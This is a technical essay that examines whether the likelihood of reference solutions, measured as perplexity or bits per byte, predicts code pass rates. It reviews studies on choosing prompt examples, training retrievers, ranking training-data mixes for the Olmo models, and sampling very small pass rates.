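For a function that finds prime factors, the highest-ranked example was factorize(1000) == [2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5], and the three lowest-ranked used the small primes 79, 67 and 83. For a function that finds a number's largest divisor other than itself, the highest-ranked inputs were 42, 55 and 44, and the lowest-ranked were again small primes, for which the answer is 1. Xu and colleagues conclude that complex inputs are informative and that simple or edge cases add little.

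Ambiguity does not explain why factorize(2147483647) == [2147483647], the second-best example for this problem, did better than factorize(79) == [79]. Both numbers are prime, so both examples would also fit a function that just puts its input in a list. Something else about the second-best example must have made the reference solution more likely, perhaps the size of the number.

### The gains in pass@1

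CodeExemplar-Free also raised CodeLlama's pass@1 by an average of 5.70 ± 2.17%, and CodeExemplar-Base by 5.05 ± 1.70%. Xu and colleagues do not say which baseline these averages refer to. Their baselines include randomly chosen examples, the original HumanEval prompt and the description alone. A gain over random examples would show that the selection works, but adding any examples might produce a gain over the description alone.

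They also do not say whether the gains are percentage points or relative improvements. If the gains are percentage points on 33 test problems, the methods solved about 1.9 and 1.7 more problems on average. CodeExemplar-Base beat random selection for every number of examples tried, but those comparisons reuse the same few problems, so they are not independent.

The gains are weak evidence for target perplexity as a surrogate. CodeExemplar-Base learned to predict target perplexity, but its gains were about the same as those of CodeExemplar-Free, which never used it. This may be because CodeExemplar-Base predicted poorly on new problems. Its rankings were much more accurate when the training data included other examples from the same problem.

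### Does a lower perplexity go with passing?

Xu and colleagues tested directly whether target perplexity correlates with pass@1 by comparing the average target perplexity of examples with which CodeLlama passed and examples with which it failed. They report 0.64 ± 0.15 for passes and 0.21 ± 0.19 for failures (± standard error), and take this as confirmation of the correlation.

These numbers cannot be perplexities, which are never below 1 and should be lower for passes, not higher.

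The numbers are most likely improvements in perplexity over using no example. The study's overview diagram labels examples with a "Perplexity Δ (target)" of 3.2, −0.2 and −1.1, and Δ usually means a change. CodeExemplar-Base also ranks examples from the highest predicted value to the lowest, which would put the worst example first if the network predicted perplexity itself. On this reading, examples that led to a pass improved perplexity more, as the proposal requires.

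This reading also has problems. The study defines the change as perplexity with examples minus perplexity without them, so an improvement is negative. CodeLlama's average perplexity also got worse by 0.14 when one example was added, whereas the averages here are positive for both passes and failures. The comparison may therefore cover different prompts or use a different unit.

If the numbers are instead the logarithm of perplexity, which can be below 1, the result contradicts the proposal, because the reference solution would be less likely under the prompts that led to a pass.

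Another number in the study has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues report that adding examples improves CodeLlama's log-perplexity by about 5.0, with the gain levelling off after six examples. Log-perplexity cannot fall below zero, and a set of problems with an average perplexity of 3.21 has an average log-perplexity of at most 1.17 nats, so that average could not improve by 5.0. The log-likelihood of a whole solution could change by that much, because it is a sum over the solution's tokens.

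A correction or the original code could settle what the numbers are, but neither seems to be public. Xu and colleagues posted the paper on 3 December 2024 and do not appear to have revised it since.

Even if the numbers are improvements, the evidence is weak. The difference between the means is 0.43. If the two means are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.15² + 0.19², or 0.24, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.90, which just includes zero. The study gives no correlation coefficient.

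The comparison also pools all the problems, although the selection methods have to identify the best example for a given problem. Suppose CodeLlama solves one problem whichever example is in the prompt, and every example improves the perplexity by 0.9. It never solves a second problem, where every example improves the perplexity by 0.1. The pooled averages are 0.9 for passes and 0.1 for failures, even though the choice of example made no difference to either problem.

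A better test would compare examples within each problem, using pass rates estimated from many samples. Testing ten examples for each of 33 problems, with 200 programs per example, would require generating 66,000 programs, which is feasible for a model the size of CodeLlama.

### Why prompts are a favourable case, and how style can still mislead

Comparing examples for one problem avoids several difficulties of comparing models. The model and the reference solution stay the same, so tokenization and program length cannot affect the ranking. If the reference share is also the same with every example, perplexity and pass rate rank the examples in the same order, even when the reference solution is unusual.

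Using perplexity also saves a lot of computation, because there are so many candidates. CodeExemplar-Free went through about 7,000 test cases from HumanEval+ in around 15 minutes on a machine with eight Nvidia V100 processors. Sampling 200 programs for each of 7,000 candidates would mean generating 1.4 million programs.

However, the reference share can change enormously. If the perplexity of a 60-token solution falls from 3.21 to 1.76 (CodeLlama's averages with no example and with the best one), the probability of the solution rises by a factor of (3.21/1.76)^60, or about 5 × 10^15. If the model already solved the problem 1% of the time, its pass rate can rise by a factor of at most 100, so the remaining factor of more than 10^13 must come from the share. Nearly all of the rise in likelihood therefore comes from the model's correct programs matching the reference more closely, rather than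 from the model being right more often.

Ranking by perplexity could still work in such a case. An example that makes the task clearer may raise both the pass rate and the share, and the best example for one may be the best for the other. But an example can also raise the share alone, as in this invented case with a 12-token reference solution:

| | No example | Example in the reference's style | Example that clarifies an edge case |
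|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Reference share | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the reference | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.095 |
| Target perplexity | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.22 |

Perplexity favours the example in the reference's style, which does not help the model solve the problem at all.

Style is a concern when the examples contain code. The input-output pairs in HumanEval+ contain no solution code, but they might still affect which algorithm the model chooses. If the reference tries every possible divisor, an example with a very large number might lead the model to write a faster search. The faster program would pass the tests, but the reference would become less likely.

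### Solved problems as examples

*Large Language Model-Aware In-Context Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of score more than a year before the CodeLlama study, but to choose examples that do contain code. Each example is a different programming problem and its solution. The paper's method, LAIL, scores an example by the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the reference solution of the problem at hand when the example is in the prompt. This is the negative logarithm of the target perplexity, so both scores rank examples identically.

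LAIL uses the reference solutions only in training. For each training problem, it finds 50 others with similar wording and scores each as a possible example. The five best become positive cases and the five worst negative ones. A retriever, a smaller model that searches for relevant items, learns to place the problem's description close to the positive cases and far from the negative ones. For a new problem, the retriever picks examples using only the description.

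Li and colleagues measured pass@1 on MBPP and on versions of it in Java and C++. The table gives their results in percent for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The last three methods train the same kind of retriever but label the training examples differently. Two of them label examples by the textual similarity between the generated program and the reference. One measures it with BLEU and the other with CodeBLEU, a variant that also compares program structure.

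| How the examples are chosen | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 20.0 | 44.8 | 21.9 |
| At random | 43.0 | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| Highest perplexity of the example's own solution | 37.8 | 47.7 | 42.9 |
| Best method based on similar descriptions | 49.2 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| Retriever trained on BLEU | 46.2 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| Retriever trained on CodeBLEU | 47.8 | 51.1 | 52.7 |
| Retriever trained on reference likelihood (LAIL) | 50.6 | 53.1 | 54.7 |

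LAIL beat the best similarity method in Python by 1.4 points, or 7 of the 500 test problems, which could be chance. But LAIL also came first in Java and C++, and in all three languages with CodeGen, an open model with 16 billion parameters. These results are better evidence than the CodeLlama study provides, because the baselines are clear and the test sets are more than ten times as large. They show that reference likelihood is a useful training signal for choosing examples, and a better one than textual similarity to the reference. Li and colleagues did not train a retriever on actual test results, so their experiments don't show how much is lost by using likelihood instead.

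Choosing examples whose own solutions have high perplexity did worse than random selection with GPT-3.5. With CodeGen, it beat random selection in Java and C++ but not in Python. The GPT-3.5 result seems to contradict the idea behind CodeExemplar-Free, but the settings differ. An unexpected input-output pair still describes the function the programmer wants, while an unexpected solution to another problem may be irrelevant. Choosing by solution perplexity also used the same examples for every test problem.

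The likelihoods can come from a different model than the one that writes the final code. A retriever trained on CodeGen's likelihoods raised GPT-3.5's Python score from 43.0% with random examples to 48.2%. This was below the 50.6% from GPT-3.5's own likelihoods and slightly below the 49.2% from the best similarity method.

### Retrieved code from a large project

In a large software project, a new function often has to use code from other files. The whole project may not fit in the prompt, so a retriever selects a few relevant pieces. *RLCoder* (2024) trains the retriever with reinforcement learning. The retriever receives a reward of 1 for choosing the piece of code that gives the reference the lowest perplexity, and 0 for any other. The reward isn't based on whether the generated code works, because setting up a whole project to run is difficult and slow, and tests may not exist. The perplexities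 come from a version of the code model DeepSeek-Coder with about 1 billion parameters.

The perplexity is a weighted one, where wᵢ is the weight of token i and c is the retrieved piece:

weighted perplexity = exp(−Σ wᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, c, earlier tokens of y) / Σ wᵢ)

The first few tokens and the names of functions and other identifiers have their own weights, meant to give them more influence. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation*, give an example of why single tokens matter. A function had to remove the oldest item from a cache, and the correct code began by calling Python's "next" function on the stored order of items. The model wrote "self" instead of "next", and the rest of its function followed from that mistake. Unweighted perplexity would count this as one bad token among many, because it scores each later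 token as if the model had written all the earlier ones correctly.

*RLCoder* reports how often the generated code matched the reference exactly and how similar the two texts were. With CodeLlama-7B, exact matches on a Python completion benchmark rose from 21.8% with ordinary retrieval to 26.6% with RLCoder. These results do not test whether likelihood can stand in for the pass rate, because training a retriever to make the reference more likely should produce more exact matches even if the pass rate stays the same.

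Duan and colleagues later ran the same method on two benchmarks with tests, RepoExec (355 tasks) and CoderEval (230 Python tasks). The table shows pass@1 in percent with ordinary retrieval and with the perplexity-trained retriever.

| Model | RepoExec, ordinary | RepoExec, trained | CoderEval, ordinary | CoderEval, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.79 | 10.82 | 15.65 | 16.09 |
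| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 14.08 | 16.68 | 20.00 | 22.61 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 12.34 | 13.80 | 19.57 | 18.26 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 15.72 | 13.75 | 24.78 | 23.48 |

Pass@1 rose in all four comparisons with DeepSeek-Coder but fell in three of the four with CodeLlama. Since a DeepSeek-Coder model supplied the perplexities, the retriever may have learned what helps that family of models. However, the differences are small, and each of the two drops on CoderEval amounts to three tasks. The method also lets the retriever stop early and return fewer pieces, so the perplexity reward was not the only change.

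With the larger DeepSeek-Coder on RepoExec, pass@1 rose by 2.6 points while pass@5 fell from 28.73% to 28.17%. Such a small drop may be noise, but we would also expect a drop if the retrieved code made the model's attempts more alike.

In *MRCoder*, Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) got less favourable results on CoderEval. With five retrieved pieces, Qwen2.5-Coder (a code model from Alibaba) scored 30.0% with the perplexity-trained retriever and 37.0% with BM25, a standard method that matches words. DeepSeek-Coder also did worse with the trained retriever, scoring 27.4% against 30.0% with BM25. This is evidence that the retriever doesn't reliably help the family that supplied the perplexities. On a larger benchmark, DevEval, the trained retriever tied with BM25 for Qwen2.5-Coder at 15.9% and beat it for DeepSeek-Coder, by 26.1% to 23.2%.

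The comparison by Wang and colleagues does not isolate the effect of perplexity either. The trained retriever tended to choose shorter pieces of code, so its five pieces contained about 2,000 tokens on average, while BM25's contained about 3,100. Some of the difference in pass rates may come from the amount of code in the prompt.

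## Ranking training data with small models

Developers also use the likelihood of reference solutions when they choose the text and code that a new model will learn from. A full training run on every candidate dataset would take too much time and computing power. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. Developers therefore usually train a small model on each candidate dataset, and then train the large model on the dataset that produced the best small one.

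Small models, with up to about a billion parameters, pass almost no coding tests, so their pass rates are of little use for ranking training datasets. Developers instead rank the datasets by the likelihood that the small models assign to reference solutions. This works only if small models' likelihoods rank datasets in the same order as large models' pass rates.

### Decision accuracy

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how well small models predict which data is best for larger ones. In April 2025 they released 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 training corpora, 14 model sizes and 3 random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. The models range from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters. A full training run used about 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion for the largest size. The corpora are mostly public collections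 of web text. Some are variants that filter the pages more strictly, mix two collections or leave out a component such as code.

The 1-billion-parameter models play the part of the large run. For every pair of corpora, Magnusson and colleagues checked whether the small models picked the same winner as the large ones:

decision accuracy = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[sign(ŷA − ŷB) = sign(yA − yB)]

P is the set of all pairs of corpora A and B, ŷ is the small model's score, and y is the average score of the three large models with different seeds. The bracket equals 1 if the two signs agree and 0 otherwise. If the small models rank three corpora in the order A, B, C and the large ones in the order A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs, so decision accuracy is 67%. Twenty-five corpora form 300 pairs, so a decision accuracy of 80% means the small and large models agree on 240 of them.

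Guessing gets 50% of pairs right on average, but a single random ranking of 25 corpora can easily score anywhere from 36% to 64%. The range is this wide because the 300 pairs share the same 25 corpora and so are not independent. The measure also counts all mistakes equally, whether the two corpora are nearly identical or the wrong choice ruins the large model.

The main benchmarks in *DataDecide* are ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Magnusson and colleagues ranked the training corpora by the average accuracy of models with 150 million parameters. This ranking correctly predicted which corpus would produce the better large model in about 80% of pairs, and it took about 2% of the compute of a large run. The researchers also tried scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of several small models and extended to a larger size, but none of the eight versions was more accurate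 for the same compute.

### Predicting test results from likelihoods

On HumanEval and MBPP, the small models' own test results predicted the winner little better than guessing. Magnusson and colleagues then scored the small models by a measure they call CORRECT PROB, the average probability of the correct answer over N problems:

CORRECT PROB = (1/N) × Σ P(rᵢ | xᵢ)

For code, the correct answer rᵢ is the reference solution to problem xᵢ. In most of their comparisons, Magnusson and colleagues also divide the score by the answer's length in characters. Decision accuracy rose to about 80% on both code benchmarks when the small models were scored this way and the large models were still scored by their actual test results. This is direct evidence that likelihoods from small models can predict which data will lead to more passing programs at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues estimate that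 such predictions need 0.01% of the compute of a large run. By their formula (6 × parameters × training tokens), that is the compute used to train a model with about 10 million parameters.

CORRECT PROB averages probabilities, while perplexity and bits per byte are based on averages of their logarithms. Since P(r | x) = p × s, where p is the pass rate and s is the reference share, the version without division by length averages the product of the two. If the share were the same for every problem and every corpus, this version would rank the corpora as the pass rate does. In practice, a few problems with short solutions dominate the average. Suppose a small model has a perplexity of 2 on a 12-token solution and 3 on a 60-token solution. The short one has a probability of 1 in 4,096 and the long one about 2 × 10^(−29), so the long one contributes almost nothing. In bits per byte, every problem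 counts, including those the model is far from solving. The 80% for CORRECT PROB therefore may not hold for bits per byte.

Some of the 80% may also come from the easy task of telling corpora with code from those without it. Seven of the 25 corpora include a dedicated source of code, and the other 18 are web text or collections from which the researchers removed the code. In 126 of the 300 pairs, therefore, only one corpus has such a source. If the corpora with code always produce models that program better, a measure that only detects the code, and picks at random in the other 174 pairs, would reach 71%. A developer who has already decided to include code and is choosing which code to use faces a harder comparison than the average one in *DataDecide*.

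On two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and Minerva MATH, the small models' likelihoods predicted the large models' accuracy no better than the small models' accuracy did, and both were close to guessing. But decision accuracy rose above 80% when Magnusson and colleagues scored the large models by CORRECT PROB too. Accuracy may have been harder to predict because models with a billion parameters solve so few maths problems that their ranking is mostly noise, or because the likelihood of a worked solution has little to do with getting the answer right. Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether scoring the large models by likelihood instead of accuracy is justified.

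On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the advantage of likelihood depended on model size. CORRECT PROB did at least as well as accuracy for most small models, with a clear gain on five of the ten benchmarks. But as the models grew, its decision accuracy on those benchmarks stayed roughly flat, while that of plain accuracy rose. Accuracy tended to do better once a small run used more than about a tenth of the large run's compute. This pattern is consistent with accuracy being a noisy measure of the right quantity and likelihood a steady measure of a slightly different one, since larger models reduce only the noise.

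TOTAL PROB, a related measure, adds up the probabilities of all the answer options, including the wrong ones. It predicted which training data was best about as well as CORRECT PROB did. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that TOTAL PROB reflects how much text on the subject a model was trained on. The probability of a reference solution could reflect the same thing, because a corpus with more Python makes both correct and buggy Python programs more probable. For multiple-choice questions, a researcher can correct for this by subtracting the probability of the wrong answers or dividing by it. HumanEval and MBPP do not include wrong programs, so someone would have to write them first.

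### Signal and noise

In August 2025, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used the same models to ask why some benchmarks give better decisions than others. Several of them had also worked on *DataDecide*. They reasoned that small models can rank datasets reliably only if the differences between their scores are large compared with the random wobble in each score. They measure this with three quantities:

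signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last n scores / mean of those scores

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

Heineman and colleagues measured signal by comparing models trained on different corpora with similar compute. They measured noise by comparing checkpoints from the end of a single training run, where the model barely changes. For the 25 models with a billion parameters, they calculated noise from each model's last five checkpoints and averaged the results.

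Suppose the models average 5% on MBPP and range from 4% to 6%, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between checkpoints. The signal is 2/5 = 0.4 and the noise is 1/5 = 0.2, so the ratio is 2. Now suppose the same models average 1.0 bits per byte and range from 0.8 to 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between checkpoints. The signal is again 0.4 but the noise is 0.01, so the ratio is 40.

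Comparing a model's checkpoints is a substitute for training it repeatedly, and takes less compute. To check this, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between these runs. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

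Heineman and colleagues then replaced the usual score of each benchmark with the bits per byte of its correct answers. The table gives the results for code, usually scored by pass@1, and maths, usually scored by the share of correct final answers. Decision accuracy measures how well the ranking of models with 150 million parameters predicts the ranking of models with a billion. Scaling-law error is the relative error when models with up to about a billion parameters are used to predict the score of OLMo 2 13B, an earlier Allen Institute model with 13 billion parameters.

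| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual score → BPB | Scaling-law error, usual score → BPB | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score → BPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 68.3% → 95.3% | 23.6% → 1.0% | 2.0 → 41.8 |
| MBPP+ | 62.7% → 93.0% | 39.5% → 8.9% | 1.7 → 30.8 |
| HumanEval | 74.3% → 95.7% | 9.2% → 7.9% | 6.1 → 25.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 66.0% → 96.3% | 29.7% → 7.1% | 5.5 → 27.4 |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% → 90.0% | 11.9% → 1.9% | 1.9 → 88.6 |
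| GSM8K | 46.0% → 76.7% | 38.6% → 5.9% | 1.2 → 7.0 |

A ratio of 2.0 for pass@1 on MBPP is very low. Twenty-five equally good models would produce a ratio of about 4 by chance if their scores varied as much as one model's score does between checkpoints. The models probably did differ in quality, because decision accuracy on MBPP was above the range that guessing would usually give. When a model solves almost nothing, its score varies a lot relative to its mean, which raises the average noise and lowers the ratio. Even so, pass@1 on MBPP is a poor way to compare models of this size, and bits per byte is far steadier.

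### What the bits-per-byte figures predict

A decision accuracy of 95% looks like much stronger support for likelihood than the 80% in *DataDecide*. Whether it is depends on how Heineman and colleagues scored the large models. Their formula for one pair of datasets, a and b, is

1[sign(B(sa) − B(sb)) = sign(B(ma) − B(mb))]

where s stands for the small models, m for the large ones and B for the score. The same B appears on both sides. When B is bits per byte, the formula compares the bits per byte of small models with the bits per byte of large models, and no test result enters into it.

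The appendix supports this reading. It lists decision accuracy separately for bits per byte and for the usual score, with no block that combines the two. It also lists the errors in predicting each measure separately.

The maths results are similar. In *DataDecide*, small models' likelihoods on Minerva MATH predicted how pairs of training datasets would rank by large models' accuracy barely better than guessing, but predicted the ranking by large models' likelihoods in over 80% of pairs. Heineman and colleagues used models from the same collection and report 90.0% for Minerva MATH with bits per byte. This figure is consistent with predicting likelihoods. If it were for predicting accuracy, the two studies would contradict each other.

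The decision accuracies of 95.3% for MBPP and 95.7% for HumanEval are evidence that bits per byte ranks datasets in nearly the same order at both model sizes, but not that it agrees with tests. A measure can be perfectly consistent and still useless. Suppose a developer scored each model by the percentage of its training data that came from Wikipedia. The score would be the same for small and large models trained on the same corpus and would not vary between checkpoints, so decision accuracy would be 100% and the signal-to-noise ratio infinite, whether or not Wikipedia helps a model write programs.

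The scaling-law errors need similar care. Heineman and colleagues predict a score in two steps:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

score = a / (1 + e^(−k(loss − L₀))) + b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the small models, and this B is unrelated to the score B above. The loss is computed from the likelihood of the correct answers, so the first equation predicts the likelihood the large model will assign to the reference solutions. The second converts that prediction into a pass rate. The 1.0% error on MBPP is for predicting likelihood, not test results. The 23.6% error includes the conversion to pass@1, so the difference shows how much accuracy a developer can lose in that step.

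Comparing the two percentages exaggerates that loss, however, because pass rates change much more with model size than bits per byte do. Suppose a small model has 0.80 bits per byte and a pass rate of 5%, while a large one has 0.65 and 22%. Predicting that the large model would score the same as the small one would give an error of 23% for bits per byte and 77% for the pass rate.

The errors for pass@1 are also based on predictions for a single large model, so they are unstable. HumanEval and HumanEval+ contain the same problems, yet the error is 9.2% for HumanEval and 29.7% for HumanEval+. In a second set of results in the appendix, HumanEval has the larger error, at 24.0% compared with 3.9% for HumanEval+. The two analyses may have used different sets of small models.

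The appendix also gives higher decision accuracies for pass@1 than the main results, at 76.0% for MBPP and 80.0% for HumanEval. It lists the small models as having 60 million parameters instead of 150 million, but its bits-per-byte figures on these benchmarks match the main results to within rounding. Bits per byte is much steadier than pass@1 in both versions, but exactly how much steadier is uncertain.

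That leaves the 80% in *DataDecide* as the best evidence that likelihoods from small models predict test results. It may understate how well they work, because the large models' test results are noisy too. Magnusson and colleagues found that when the same model was retrained, its accuracy could vary with a standard deviation as high as 2 percentage points on most of the multiple-choice benchmarks. Suppose noise reverses the measured order of the large models in 10% of pairs, independently of any errors in the likelihoods. Then a perfect prediction of the true order would score only 90%, and a measure that scores 80% would predict the true order correctly in 87.5% of pairs.

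A direct test of bits per byte would compare its values for small models with the pass@1 of large ones. Heineman and colleagues published both measures for the same models, so this comparison needs no new training.

### How the Olmo 3 developers used bits per byte

For Olmo 3, released at the end of 2025, Ettinger and colleagues applied these findings by splitting their evaluation of base models (models without instruction tuning or other post-training) into two main suites. They used Base Easy, which measures bits per byte on the correct answers to a range of benchmarks, for experiments with models of up to about a billion parameters. They used Base Main, which measures ordinary scores, including pass rates on code, for larger runs and later stages of training.

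Base Easy also includes MBPP solutions translated into 17 programming languages. Bits per byte requires only these translated solutions, while measuring pass rates would also require translating the tests and running code in every language. The translation may affect the result, though, because a solution that follows the structure of the Python original may not be what an experienced programmer would write in another language.

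To decide when to switch suites, Ettinger and colleagues evaluated 25 small models and 70 open models from other developers, with training compute from 10^18 to 10^25 operations. Bits per byte distinguished the small models on each group of tasks, and the large models could still improve on the ordinary scores. *Signal and Noise* also supports switching. The signal-to-noise ratio of pass@1 on MBPP was 0.88 for heavily trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters and 5.09 at 7 billion. These models came from many developers and differed in more than their data, so the ratios are only a rough guide to choosing datasets.

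Pass rates remain noisy in large models. The Olmo developers tried to reduce this noise by drawing more programs per problem when estimating pass@k. They also excluded CruxEval, a test of predicting a program's inputs and outputs, from the code average because its scores varied too much between checkpoints. Even large models can have pass rates close to zero on harder problems. The finished 32-billion-parameter base model solved 65.8% of HumanEval but only 2.0% of a set of problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews.

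Bits per byte had its largest role in choosing the data mix, meaning the proportions of different kinds of text and code in the training data. The developers did this in three steps:

1. They trained many proxy models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with different proportions, and scored them on Base Easy.
2. For each benchmark task, they fitted an equation that predicts bits per byte from the proportions.
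3. They searched for the mix with the lowest predicted average bits per byte, while limiting how often the training data would repeat any one source.

About five proxy models were trained for each category of data. For web text with 24 topics, that makes 120 models, which together take about 11% of the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

Ettinger and colleagues chose a mix of web text with much more science, mathematics and software development than the web naturally has, and checked it with one-billion-parameter models. Bits per byte were 0.056 lower on average than with the natural proportions, and higher on only 13 of 54 tasks. They chose the proportions of programming languages in the same way, which raised the share of Python and lowered the shares of Java and Markdown. Nearly all the coding benchmarks improved slightly in bits per byte.

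An improvement of 0.056 bits per byte would make a 300-byte reference solution about 114,000 times as probable, since 0.056 × 300 is 16.8 bits and 2^16.8 is about 114,000. As with prompt examples, much of this increase may come from a larger reference share rather than a higher pass rate.

### Choosing the mix that scores best

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe this mixing method more fully in *Olmix*. To test how small the proxy models can be, they trained proxies and billion-parameter models on the same mixes and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was about 0.90 for proxies with 30 million parameters but fell to 0.73 for those with 1 million, which is too low to rely on. Both rankings use average bits per byte over 52 tasks in maths, code and question answering, so the correlation again measures how consistent the ranking is across model sizes.

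*Olmix* justifies its use of bits per byte by citing *Signal and Noise*, for decisions at small scale, and a study of different model families. But the decision accuracies in *Signal and Noise* compare small models' bits per byte with large models' bits per byte, rather than with their pass rates. The *DataDecide* result for code would be better support, though it used a different likelihood measure.

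A measure can agree well with pass rates across ordinary datasets and still mislead a developer who uses it to search for the best mix. The 25 corpora in *DataDecide* had not been tuned to lower the bits per byte of HumanEval solutions. A search over mixes does tune for this, so it will favour any data that makes the reference solutions more probable, including data that only matches their style. Suppose one source contains short, plainly written Python functions much like the HumanEval references, and another contains larger programs that teach a model more about solving problems. The search could favour the first source even if the second would raise the pass rate more.

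*Olmix* contains a milder example of the same problem. Its equations, fitted to small proxy models, stand in for a larger model's bits per byte. Chen and colleagues compared the mix with the lowest predicted bits per byte to mixes chosen with a penalty for departing from the natural proportions. The penalty necessarily worsened the predicted result, but one of the penalized mixes had the lowest actual bits per byte at a billion parameters. The researchers attribute this to errors in the fitted equations and to differences between small and large models. The penalty may also limit how much a mix can lower bits per byte without raising pass rates, but the experiment could not test this because it compared the mixes only by bits per byte.

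### Whether the choices raised pass rates

The finished Olmo 3 models write much better code than their predecessors. The base model with 7 billion parameters scored 49.1% on HumanEval and 43.6% on MBPP, while the OLMo 2 model of the same size scored 16.3% and 21.2%. At 32 billion parameters, the HumanEval score rose from 29.4% to 65.8% and the MBPP score from 37.1% to 59.6%.

The improvement can't all be attributed to the data mix, because the Olmo 3 developers made many other changes. They collected new data, filtered it differently and repeated the best web pages more often. They also added a second stage of training on 100 billion tokens, including 10 billion tokens of Python that a language model had rewritten to improve its style and quality. In a trial with 12.5 billion tokens of this rewritten code, the HumanEval score rose by 13.5 points. The developers chose the data for the second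 stage partly by ordinary benchmark scores, so some of the improvement came from decisions that did not rely on likelihood.

*Olmix* comes closer to isolating the effect of the mix, because it compares models with a billion parameters that differ only in their data. Its best-known result is that reusing earlier mixes when developers add or change data sources gave an 11.6% improvement "on downstream tasks" over natural proportions. A variant that recomputes a little more of the mix reached 12.0%, and its best run matched the final result of the natural proportions in about a third of the training steps. These results are all measured in average bits per byte. They show that choosing a mix to lower bits per byte in small models also lowers it in larger ones, but an 11.6% improvement in bits per byte could correspond to a large rise in pass rates or to none.

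*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) builds its proxy models by merging existing models instead of training a new one for each mix. To check the proxies' rankings, it trains 96 reference models on random mixes from a corpus of 50 billion tokens and compares benchmark scores. Researchers could use the same design to test how well likelihood predicts pass rates across 4,560 pairs of mixes, scoring the proxies on bits per byte and the reference models on code tests. Random mixes suit this test because nobody has optimised them for the surrogate.

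Even that would not show what happens when a search tunes a mix to reduce bits per byte. To find out, developers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on the tuned mix and one on an ordinary mix, and run the programs the models write against tests. The models would need to be large enough to solve a fair number of problems. Judging by the signal-to-noise ratios for MBPP, 7 billion parameters would be a better choice than 1 billion.

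## Measuring very small pass rates by sampling

Researchers can measure a very small pass rate directly, without using likelihood, by sampling enough programs that some pass the tests. The result doesn't depend on the reference share, but sampling takes a lot of computation.

### Sampling until a program passes

A fixed number of samples wastes effort on easy problems and is too small for hard ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed a method called PassUntil, which tests each program as soon as the model has written it and stops after r passes. If that takes K programs,

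estimated pass rate = r / K

If sampling stops at the second pass (r = 2) and that pass comes on the 8,000th attempt, the estimated pass rate is 2/8,000, or 0.025%. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 to save computation. They also cap the number of attempts at 10,000 for HumanEval and 100,000 for their other tasks, so in practice the method cannot measure arbitrarily small pass rates.

The formula gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the pass rate that makes the observed number of attempts most probable, but this estimate is too high on average. With a true pass rate of 1 in 10,000 and r = 1, the average estimate is about 9 in 10,000, because an early pass produces a very large estimate. For r of 2 or more, using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes this bias. The table shows how r/K varies when the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

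| Passes before stopping | Programs needed on average | Range of 90% of estimates, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.33 to 19 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.42 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.64 to 1.8 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.85 to 1.2 |

Stopping at the first pass therefore gives little more than the order of magnitude.

Hu and colleagues report results for an easy and a hard HumanEval problem, which show how differently the pass rates of two problems can improve with model size.

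| Parameters | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 billion | 0.375% | 0 |
| 0.1 billion | 5.1% | 0 |
| 0.2 billion | 35.1% | 0 |
| 0.5 billion | 36.3% | 0.0625% |
| 0.9 billion | 56.8% | 0.1875% |
| 1.5 billion | 79.7% | 0.8125% |

These figures probably come from a fixed number of samples. Before rounding, each is a multiple of 1/1,600, and sampling only until the first or second pass could not give 79.7%. A fixed sample avoids the upward bias. However, if the zeros mean no passes in 1,600 attempts, the true rates could still be as high as about 0.19%.

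Some later studies combine the two approaches. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, drew at least 16,384 samples per maths problem, then continued until they had 10 correct answers or 32,768 samples. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) varies the number of samples per problem and fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the pass rates across the whole benchmark. The fitted curve can predict pass@k for large k from fewer samples, provided the unseen small pass rates follow it.

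### Forecasting the pass rate of a larger model

Developers want to measure small pass rates partly so that they can predict how well a large model will do before they train it. An early example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes a forecast for part of HumanEval. OpenAI fitted the curve

−(average of log p over problems) = a / C^b

where p is the pass rate on a problem, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants. The models used for the fit had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

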